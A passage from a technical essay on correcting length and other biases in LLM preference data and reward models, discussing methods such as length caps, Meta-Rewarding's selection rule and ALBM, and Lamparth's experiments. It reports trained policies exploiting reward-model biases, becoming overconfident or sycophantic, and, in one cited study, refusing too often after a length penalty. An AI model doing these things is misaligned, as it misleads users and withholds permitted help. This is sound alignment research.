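The cap limits the size of a length difference but not its direction. If every chosen answer were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one, every pair would pass a cap of 1.5. Suppose the chosen answer is typically 20% longer, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm of the ratio. If these logarithms follow a normal distribution, a cap of 1.5 keeps 55% of the pairs and reduces the share with a longer chosen answer from 64% to 57%. This helps, but it discards almost half the data, including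 pairs in which the chosen answer was much shorter, which could have taught the policy to be concise.

The cap removes more pairs for some prompts than for others. When someone asks for a detailed travel plan, a good answer might need 900 tokens, while a poor one stops after 400. The ratio is 2.25, so the cap removes the pair, although the extra length is part of what makes the first answer better. Prompts whose good answers must be long can lose most of their pairs this way, and the remaining pairs are those where thoroughness mattered least. The cap can also remove pairs of very short answers that differ by only a few words, since 20 tokens against 12 is a ratio of 1.7.

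Liu and colleagues compare the finished LLM-jp-4 models with earlier models and other developers' models. These comparisons can't show whether the cap reduced length bias or removed useful examples.

### The shortest of the near-best answers

Developers can also use length to choose between answers with similar scores. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced a rule for this as part of a method in which one model writes answers, rates them, and then judges its own ratings. Let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest scores among the candidates for a prompt, and let ρ be a number between 0 and 1. The rule is:

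- chosen = the shortest answer scoring at least S_max − ρ(S_max − S_min)
- rejected = the longest answer scoring at most S_min + ρ(S_max − S_min)

Setting ρ to 0 gives the usual pair of highest and lowest scorers. A simpler variant uses a fixed tolerance. Taking the shortest answer within 0.7 points of the top score makes B the chosen answer in the example, because only B and C score at least 2.2, and B is shorter. The original rule gives these pairs:

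| ρ | Tolerance (points) | Preference pair |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | C over E |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | B over D |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | A over D |

At ρ = 0.3, the pair is the same as with a length penalty of 0.003 points per token. But the rule has a guarantee that the penalty lacks. The chosen answer can score at most ρ(S_max − S_min) below the top, and the rejected answer at most that much above the bottom, so the chosen answer's lead in raw score is always at least

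(1 − 2ρ)(S_max − S_min)

As long as ρ is below one half, the chosen answer has the higher raw score. But a severe length penalty can make the answer with the highest raw score the rejected one.

The rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't account for how much shorter an answer is, so B would still replace C if it were only 5 tokens shorter, despite scoring 0.6 points lower. The tolerance also depends on the worst candidate. Suppose a sixth answer is broken and scores −10. With ρ = 0.3, the tolerance grows from 0.69 to 3.87 points, so all five original answers count as near-best and the rule chooses the shortest of them, E, which has the lowest score of the five. Developers can prevent this by removing broken answers first or by using a fixed tolerance.

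*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tests different correction strengths in the last of four training rounds. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that rated its own answers out of 5. This test left out the step in which the model judges its own ratings. The last row gives results for a plain filter on answers longer than 2,500 characters.

| Last training round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
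|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the round | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| ρ = 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

The rule clearly controls length. The evidence that it improves quality is much weaker, because the length-controlled win rates for the three values of ρ differ by barely a point, and Wang and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4 points for models with similar win rates on this benchmark. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 also lowered the raw win rate by about 4 points.

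The plain filter had the worst length-controlled win rate and didn't shorten the answers. The judge could still favour the longer of two answers below the limit, and the filter probably removed the best candidates for prompts that needed long answers.

The right ρ also depends on the pipeline. The full method needed a ρ of 0.4 to keep the average answer to 2,003 characters, a length the simpler version reached with 0.1.

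### When scorers disagree

Developers can score each pair with several reward models and drop it if the models disagree about the winner. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three reward models each pick the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of pairs, and fewer than 2% of those have the wrong label. Now suppose a shared bias makes all three models get one pair in ten wrong, and the rest of their errors are independent. They then agree on 73% of pairs, but 14% of those have the wrong label, mostly because the filter keeps every pair affected by the shared bias.

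Shared biases seem common. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested all learned from the same Skywork collection, and all five that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers that resembled Qwen2.5's writing. A disagreement filter would work best with models trained on different data or models whose known biases point in opposite directions.

Scoring an answer several times with the same judge reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers. Yu and colleagues run their judge three times and take the median for each criterion, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averages up to 11 ratings per answer.

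Wang and colleagues filtered the human ratings in HelpSteer2 by how much raters disagreed. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which the gap was still above 2 points. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of this rise is automatic, because removing the samples with the most disagreement raises agreement among the rest. The remaining ratings may be more accurate, or may just cover easier questions.

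None of these researchers compared policies trained with and without filtering pairs by disagreement between different reward models, so the main support for this filter is the argument about independent errors.

### Rewriting one side of the pair

Rewriting adds pairs to the data set instead of removing them. A developer rewrites an answer so that only the unwanted trait changes, for example by padding it without adding facts, and labels the version without the trait "chosen". Since both versions have the same content, the pair teaches the model that padding alone makes an answer worse.

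Bharadwaj and colleagues used a looser version of this to repair reward models. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

The label is probably correct, because the chosen answer was already better and the rewriting probably made the other one worse. But the two answers still differ in content, so a reward model can often identify the better answer without learning anything about the trait. A padded copy of the chosen answer would isolate the trait better, but it would teach the model that the trait is always bad, which is wrong for lists and useful detail.

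The repair reduced the average rate at which the reward models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The change varied by trait:

| Trait | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure (mainly lists) | +4.7 |

The two traits that got worse were lists and flattery, which the reward models hadn't favoured more often than people did, so training the models to dislike them moved the models away from human judgement. A developer should compare a reward model's preferences with people's before generating any rewritten pairs, because the method trains the model against a trait whether or not it was biased towards it.

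Rewriting can also leave traces that a model learns to recognise. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer in the repair pairs, so a reward model could partly learn to score GPT-4o's style lower. This can't explain the improvement on vagueness and jargon, because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in each test pair. The repaired models' average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with them.

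Developers could also put rewritten pairs directly into the policy's DPO data, but the rewritten answers may look unlike anything the policy writes. Yu and colleagues raise this concern about artificially altered examples and prefer to pair the model's own answers. Making an answer less likely achieves little if the policy would almost never have written it.

### Keeping the human mix of preferences

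People may prefer one answer for its conciseness and another for its vivid language or safe tone. If the scorer rewards one of these qualities more reliably than the others, repeated training gradually pushes every answer toward it. Kim and colleagues designed Preference Feature Preservation to keep the mix of reasons close to that in human data.

One method divides the reasons for a preference into five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each group has five options, such as clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency for style. GPT-4o examines 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and infers which option in each group best explains the preference. Small classifiers then learn to predict these options from the prompt alone.

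The classifiers tend to miss uncommon options, so the next step adjusts their predictions. Suppose conciseness was the deciding style in 20% of the original pairs, but the classifier gives it an average probability of 8% on new prompts. The method looks for new probabilities that average 20% while staying as close as possible to the original predictions. It then samples one option per group for each prompt, and GPT-4o turns these options into a system prompt, such as an instruction to be concise and warm.

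GPT-4o writes two versions of this system prompt, and the policy uses each to generate one answer. The policy's own DPO reward determines which answer is preferred, as in DICE. Unlike a filter, this method influences the answers before they are scored.

A baseline called SPA uses the same kind of score without the system prompts, so it is a fairer comparison than the PairRM pipeline. The table shows both after four rounds, along with two reduced versions of the method.

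| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPA | 14.2% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| System prompts with random options | 11.6% | 1,211 | 6.76 |
| Options from the classifiers | 12.5% | 1,226 | 6.45 |
| Options adjusted to the human mix | 15.2% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The full method produced answers half as long as SPA's, probably mostly because of the system prompts or the initial training with them. Matching the human mix doesn't seem to be the reason, since answers were almost as short with random options. Matching may have improved quality, since the win rate was 2.7 points higher than with unadjusted predictions. But when Kim and colleagues kept the matching and used only one system prompt per question, the win rate fell to 10.8%. The full method's 1-point lead over SPA is also smaller than the variation they found between repeated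 runs of another method.

The method did better on a test of honesty and harmlessness, in which a model has to rank the better of two existing answers higher. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% for honesty and from 47% to 73% for harmlessness. Both fell for SPA and for the PairRM pipeline. The test measures how the policy's internal reward ranks existing answers, so the answers the policy writes itself may not have improved as much.

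Matching human data also preserves its flaws. If the original labellers often preferred a confident tone to a correct answer, the method would keep that preference at its original frequency. The method also can't control traits outside its 25 options, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

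## How a correction can create a new bias

A length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still make the policy worse. The penalty may be too strong, it may reduce a trait that people partly wanted, or it may push the policy towards another unwanted trait that nobody was measuring. Using a smaller penalty, as a developer would naturally try when quality drops, solves only the first of these problems.

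### When a smaller penalty helps and when it doesn't

Suppose a reward model overscores every answer by 0.002 points per token. One answer has 300 tokens and deserves 2.0 points, and another has 200 tokens and deserves 1.7. The reward model gives them 2.6 and 2.1. Because the error per token is constant, a penalty of 0.002 per token recovers the right scores. A penalty of 0.006 gives 0.8 and 0.9, so the shorter, worse answer scores higher.

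Extra length may also improve the answer to one prompt and only pad the answer to another. Suppose that for a travel plan request, a thorough answer of 900 tokens scores 3.5 and a thin one of 400 tokens scores 2.9. For a simple factual question, a padded answer of 150 tokens scores 2.0 and a better one of 50 tokens scores 1.8. The better factual answer wins only if the penalty λ exceeds 0.002 per token, but the thorough travel plan loses once λ exceeds 0.0012. No single λ ranks both pairs correctly, so the correction has to treat the two prompts differently.

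A length penalty can also change traits that it doesn't mention. Lamparth analyses a simplified case in which the reward is a weighted sum of traits, and those traits follow a joint normal distribution among the starting policy's answers. Subtracting λ per token then changes the average of any other trait by

−λ · Cov(length, trait) / β

where β is the price of drifting from the reference model. Suppose the policy's answers tend to contain one more caveat for every 100 extra tokens. A penalty that shortens the average answer by 40 tokens then removes 0.4 caveats, and half that penalty removes 20 tokens and 0.2 caveats. No value of λ gives shorter answers without the loss of caveats.

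In this simplified case, the change doesn't depend on how the reward model scores caveats. Caveats disappear because they tend to appear in longer responses. When candidates are chosen by rank, removing one influence on the ranking also strengthens all the others. Suppose quality, length and a confident tone contribute equally to the spread of scores and are uncorrelated. The best of 16 candidates will then be about 1.0 standard deviation above average on each of them. If a correction removes the contribution of length, the best candidate will be about 1.25 standard deviations above average on quality and on confident tone. This helps if the remaining influences are mostly quality and hurts if they are mostly other biases.

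Lamparth suggests training with several fractions of a penalty to tell whether it is too strong or has the wrong target. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full penalty was too strong. If none does, the penalty was removing something useful. The test is not conclusive, because a weak penalty could improve the average answer while still making good travel plans lose comparisons.

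### When people wanted the longer answer

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a correction treats all length as bias. They trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared an ordinary reward model with two existing corrections and one of their own.

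Length balancing, from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), corrects the training data. It groups the pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens, then discards pairs until the preferred answer is longer as often as it is shorter for each difference. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 300, balancing discards 200 of the 500. In the original experiments, the length bias remained on one data set despite balancing.

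The other existing correction, Odin, changes the reward model. It splits the reward into a length score and a quality score, each produced by its own output layer (or "head"). Developers discard the length score before training the policy.

Bu and colleagues also divided the test comparisons by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. A failure means the reward model gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected. ALBM is their method.

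| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures when people chose the longer answer | Failures when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin (two heads) | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both existing corrections nearly removed the correlation with length, but they lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points and more than doubled failures in the comparisons where people had preferred the longer answer. Judging from the uncorrected model's figures, people chose the longer answer about 59% of the time, so a rule that always picked the longer one would have been about as accurate as the model with either correction.

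Some of the increase in failures is automatic, because the uncorrected model was heavily biased towards long answers and so was bound to do well whenever the long answer had won. Any model that ignores length loses that advantage. Bu and colleagues call these comparisons "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by what people chose rather than by what the prompt required. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, though for length balancing it could also come from the smaller training set, since that method discards data. Training a model on a random sample of the same size would have shown how much the lost data mattered.

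*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which introduced the FiMi-RM method, splits its test data in the same way but treats similar accuracy on the two halves as a sign of success. By that standard, length balancing and Odin did best in the table. Which reading is right depends on why people chose the longer answers. A good reward model should do equally well on both halves if those answers just happened to be longer, but if people wanted the detail, a reward model that ignores it misses part of what they preferred.

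ALBM keeps the length score and adds it back with a weight that depends on the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

This could solve the problem with the travel plan and the factual question. In practice, it reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't reliably prevent it. With two other base models, and on a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, ALBM was more accurate than both existing corrections but slightly less accurate than no correction. The loss also varied a lot with the data. On conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, length balancing cut the correlation with length from 0.66 to 0.32 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

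Bu and colleagues then trained policies with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

| Reward model used in training | Average length (tokens) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 261 | – | – | – |
| Length-balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Odin | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

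The policy trained on length-balanced data wrote answers less than half as long as the uncorrected policy's, and shorter than its own average of 198 tokens before this training. That looks like overcorrection, though GPT-4o probably favours long answers too, and the win rates don't adjust for length. Odin's results fit the idea that length matters on only some questions. Its policy won 26% and lost 40% of comparisons on questions where people had preferred the longer answer, but won 30% and lost 22% on the rest.

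### Shorter answers and misplaced confidence

Lamparth's experiment, published in May 2026, is the clearest test of whether a correction moves a problem to another trait. Lamparth trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt (here four) and makes the model more likely to give answers like those that score above the group's average.

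The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives averages over the four runs.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
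| TriviaQA (open-ended facts) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned under pressure | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. Stated confidence is the average of these probabilities, and calibration error measures how far they are from actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one. The last row is from a sycophancy test in which the user challenges a correct answer.

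The penalty worked as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But with the stronger penalty, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while its stated confidence rose slightly. Its confidence also predicted less well whether its answers were correct. Training without a penalty left all of these measures about where they started, so the penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning in general. The changes in confidence and trivia accuracy were all statistically significant at a penalty of 8 and borderline at 4.

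Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from lost accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at a penalty of 8, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The policy mainly became less accurate without lowering its confidence, rather than learning to sound confident. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at a penalty of 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs differed a good deal.

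The policy had no serious length problem to begin with. Training without a penalty lengthened its answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because training capped them at 256. A penalty of 4 roughly restored the original length, and a penalty of 8 cut answers well below it. Clear harm appeared only at 8, so that penalty may have been too strong. The experiment included only one weaker penalty, so it can't rule this out. TriviaQA also gives no credit for brevity, so a moderate penalty was unlikely to raise the score.

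Lamparth plausibly suggests that a length penalty discourages caveats when the reward model already scores them low. Fein and colleagues found this bias in the same reward model, which rarely scored a hedged correct maths answer above a plainly stated wrong one. But the experiment didn't test whether the reward model's scores rose with stated confidence. It also didn't count refusals, which would lower trivia accuracy. Lamparth considers more refusals unlikely because no change in how the policy uses the confidence scale could explain the drop in accuracy. That is true, but refusals could still explain it, since a refusal counts as a wrong answer whatever confidence comes with it.

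Other traits are also tied to length. Lamparth separately analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts describing a personal conflict. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty on such prompts could therefore favour sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy scores showed no consistent change.

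The new problem can also be excessive caution rather than overconfidence. Lamparth cites an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three other models with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policies refused too often. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy. If both results hold up, you can't predict which trait will change just from knowing that a developer penalised length.

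### Whether this happens with preference pairs

Lamparth's experiment used online reinforcement learning on a small model rather than training on a fixed set of preference pairs. In GRPO, the policy keeps generating new answers, and the penalty affects how strongly training reinforces each one, whereas in DPO the penalty has an effect only when it changes which answers form the pair.

A similar shift seems possible with DPO. If a penalty makes the chosen answers shorter, and the shorter candidates contain fewer caveats, DPO will train the policy to leave caveats out. Nobody seems to have tested this. Of the 30 published methods that Lamparth surveyed, including several for DPO, none was evaluated for confidence in the trained policy's answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports higher length-controlled win rates for policies trained with its corrected reward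 model, but win rates don't measure whether those policies became overconfident.

The closest DPO result is probably from Dong and colleagues, whose hand-set penalty cut length far more with little change in knowledge and maths scores. Their tests didn't measure stated confidence either. A comparable experiment would build two sets of pairs from the same candidates, one with the penalty and one without, train a policy on each, and give both policies the trivia test.

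### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth classifies corrections by comparing two policies, one trained with the correction and one without. The classification depends on whether real quality improved and whether any unwanted trait besides the targeted one changed.

| Real quality | No other unwanted trait changed | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Success | Contaminated success |
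| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can mean that the penalty is too strong or that it penalizes something useful, and the test with fractions of the penalty is needed to tell these apart. A contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean success, because the answers are better and the improvement hides the new problem. Lamparth adds a category for corrections whose outcome depends on the audit set used to estimate them. For example, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human judgements but fail when fitted to a language model's judgements.

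"Substitution" here means any change in another unwanted trait, including a reduction. If a length penalty also made the policy flatter users less and its answers improved, the result would count as a contaminated success in the table, although most developers would welcome it. In real experiments no average stays exactly the same, so Lamparth also gives a version that ignores changes too small to distinguish from noise.

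### What an audit set can't show

Lamparth proves that no score computed only on an audit set (a fixed collection of answers) can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the audit set is very large, covers many traits and includes perfect ratings of real quality.

The proof builds one reward model whose score is the sum of length, a second unwanted trait and real quality, all measured in standard deviations. These three are uncorrelated in the audit set. The correction removes length from the score, and the proof applies it to four starting policies whose answers follow different patterns. The changes in quality below use β = 1 and a value of 0.1, which I chose, for one correlation that the proof leaves as a small positive number.

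| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with the second trait | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Discouraging length improves a policy's answers if the longer ones tend to be worse, and makes them worse if the longer ones tend to be better. The audit set contains none of these policies' answers, so every score computed on it is the same in all four cases. Huang and colleagues' length calibration showed the same gap in practice.

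The theorem shows only that audit scores can mislead. Lamparth cites experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised policies against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. A better audit score is therefore a fairly good sign of a better policy, but reward models with similar scores still produced noticeably different policies.

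The proof also depends on the audit set being different from the starting policy's answers. The candidates used to build preference pairs are already a large sample of those answers. If developers had ratings of the candidates' real quality and knew β, they could estimate a correction's effect by weighting each candidate as the trained policy would. Lamparth accepts this exception but warns that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

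For DPO, Lamparth proves a version of the theorem only for corrections to the reward implied by a finished policy. Re-ranking candidates changes the training data instead, and Lamparth expects the same conclusion there but doesn't prove it. The classification itself still applies, because it only compares the two trained policies.

A companion theorem states that answers from both policies, a measure of real quality and a list of unwanted traits are enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the measure and the list are hard to obtain.

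### Thirty published methods

Lamparth surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five, including the work of Bu and colleagues, showed real quality falling in at least one setting. Two of these five, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, are in this group because of Lamparth's own re-tests. Another 12 reported that the trained policy improved but didn't report the effect on a stated list of other unwanted traits. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the trained policy's quality changed.

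The 30 corrections didn't necessarily fail. The 12 with improved policies may all be clean successes, and some of the five that failed in one setting, such as Fein and colleagues' projection, worked well in others. The standard is new and demanding, so earlier work unsurprisingly doesn't meet it. The more useful finding is that researchers consistently left out the same measurement. For example, length penalties could obviously affect caveats, but nobody in the survey checked the trained policy for this side effect.

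Lamparth acknowledges several limits. The training experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single language model graded the trivia answers. Unmeasured traits, such as politeness or formatting, may also have changed, so even a correction that passes every test could introduce a bias that the tests don't cover. The classification compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and too hesitant on the other half.

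### Who decides that a trait is unwanted

The classification needs a list of "spurious" traits, which are traits that don't affect an answer's real quality when everything else about the answer is fixed. Preference data can't supply this list, because the comparisons don't show which trait people liked in the winning answer.

Lamparth replies that a developer who corrects for a trait has already declared it spurious, so the framework only applies the developer's own judgment. This is fair, but it makes the verdict depend on what the developer declared. The training experiment treats stated confidence as spurious, so its result counts as harmful substitution. If confidence counted as part of quality, which seems reasonable when the model is right, the same twelve runs would count as overcorrection, even though the policy's answers would be just as wrong.

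People also disagree about which traits in an answer are unwanted. Lamparth cites work by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who tested how well simple principles predict human choices. A principle that prefers neutral answers to informative ones matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in the PRISM data set but 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena. A correction against bland, neutral answers would therefore move a reward model towards the preferences in Chatbot Arena and away from those in PRISM.

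The definition can also miss a substitution when the new trait is partly useful. It usually treats length as relevant to quality, because detail sometimes helps, so a correction for flattery that made answers much longer might not count as substitution. Lamparth therefore describes the classification as conservative, meaning that it misses some substitutions but is less likely to produce false positives.

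### Rules against hedging and penalties per token

A written rubric could produce overconfidence more directly than a length penalty. A rubric that deducts a point whenever an answer comments on itself would penalize empty self-praise, such as "this is a complete answer", but also useful warnings, such as "I haven't been able to check this date". When the grader can't tell which of two answers is correct, the one that admits doubt would lose. The deduction would also add to the penalty that reward models already apply to hedging. A separate criterion for unjustified certainty would help offset this, much as Gaebler and colleagues score harsh and soft feedback separately.

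A penalty per token can also treat languages unequally, because the same text may take more tokens in one language than in another. If a paragraph takes 100 tokens in English and 200 in Tamil, a penalty with λ = 0.003 subtracts 0.3 points in English and 0.6 in Tamil. If the reward model's length bias depends on the amount of text rather than the number of tokens, a penalty that exactly cancels the bias in English would be twice as strong as it should be in Tamil, and would create a preference for short answers there. The penalty would also favour candidates that answer a Tamil prompt in English.

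This bias follows from arithmetic, but how much it affects trained policies is an open question. Counting characters instead of tokens would help with some languages but not all, since Chinese, for example, needs far fewer characters than English for the same content. Choosing λ separately for each language avoids the problem if each language has enough candidates to estimate it.
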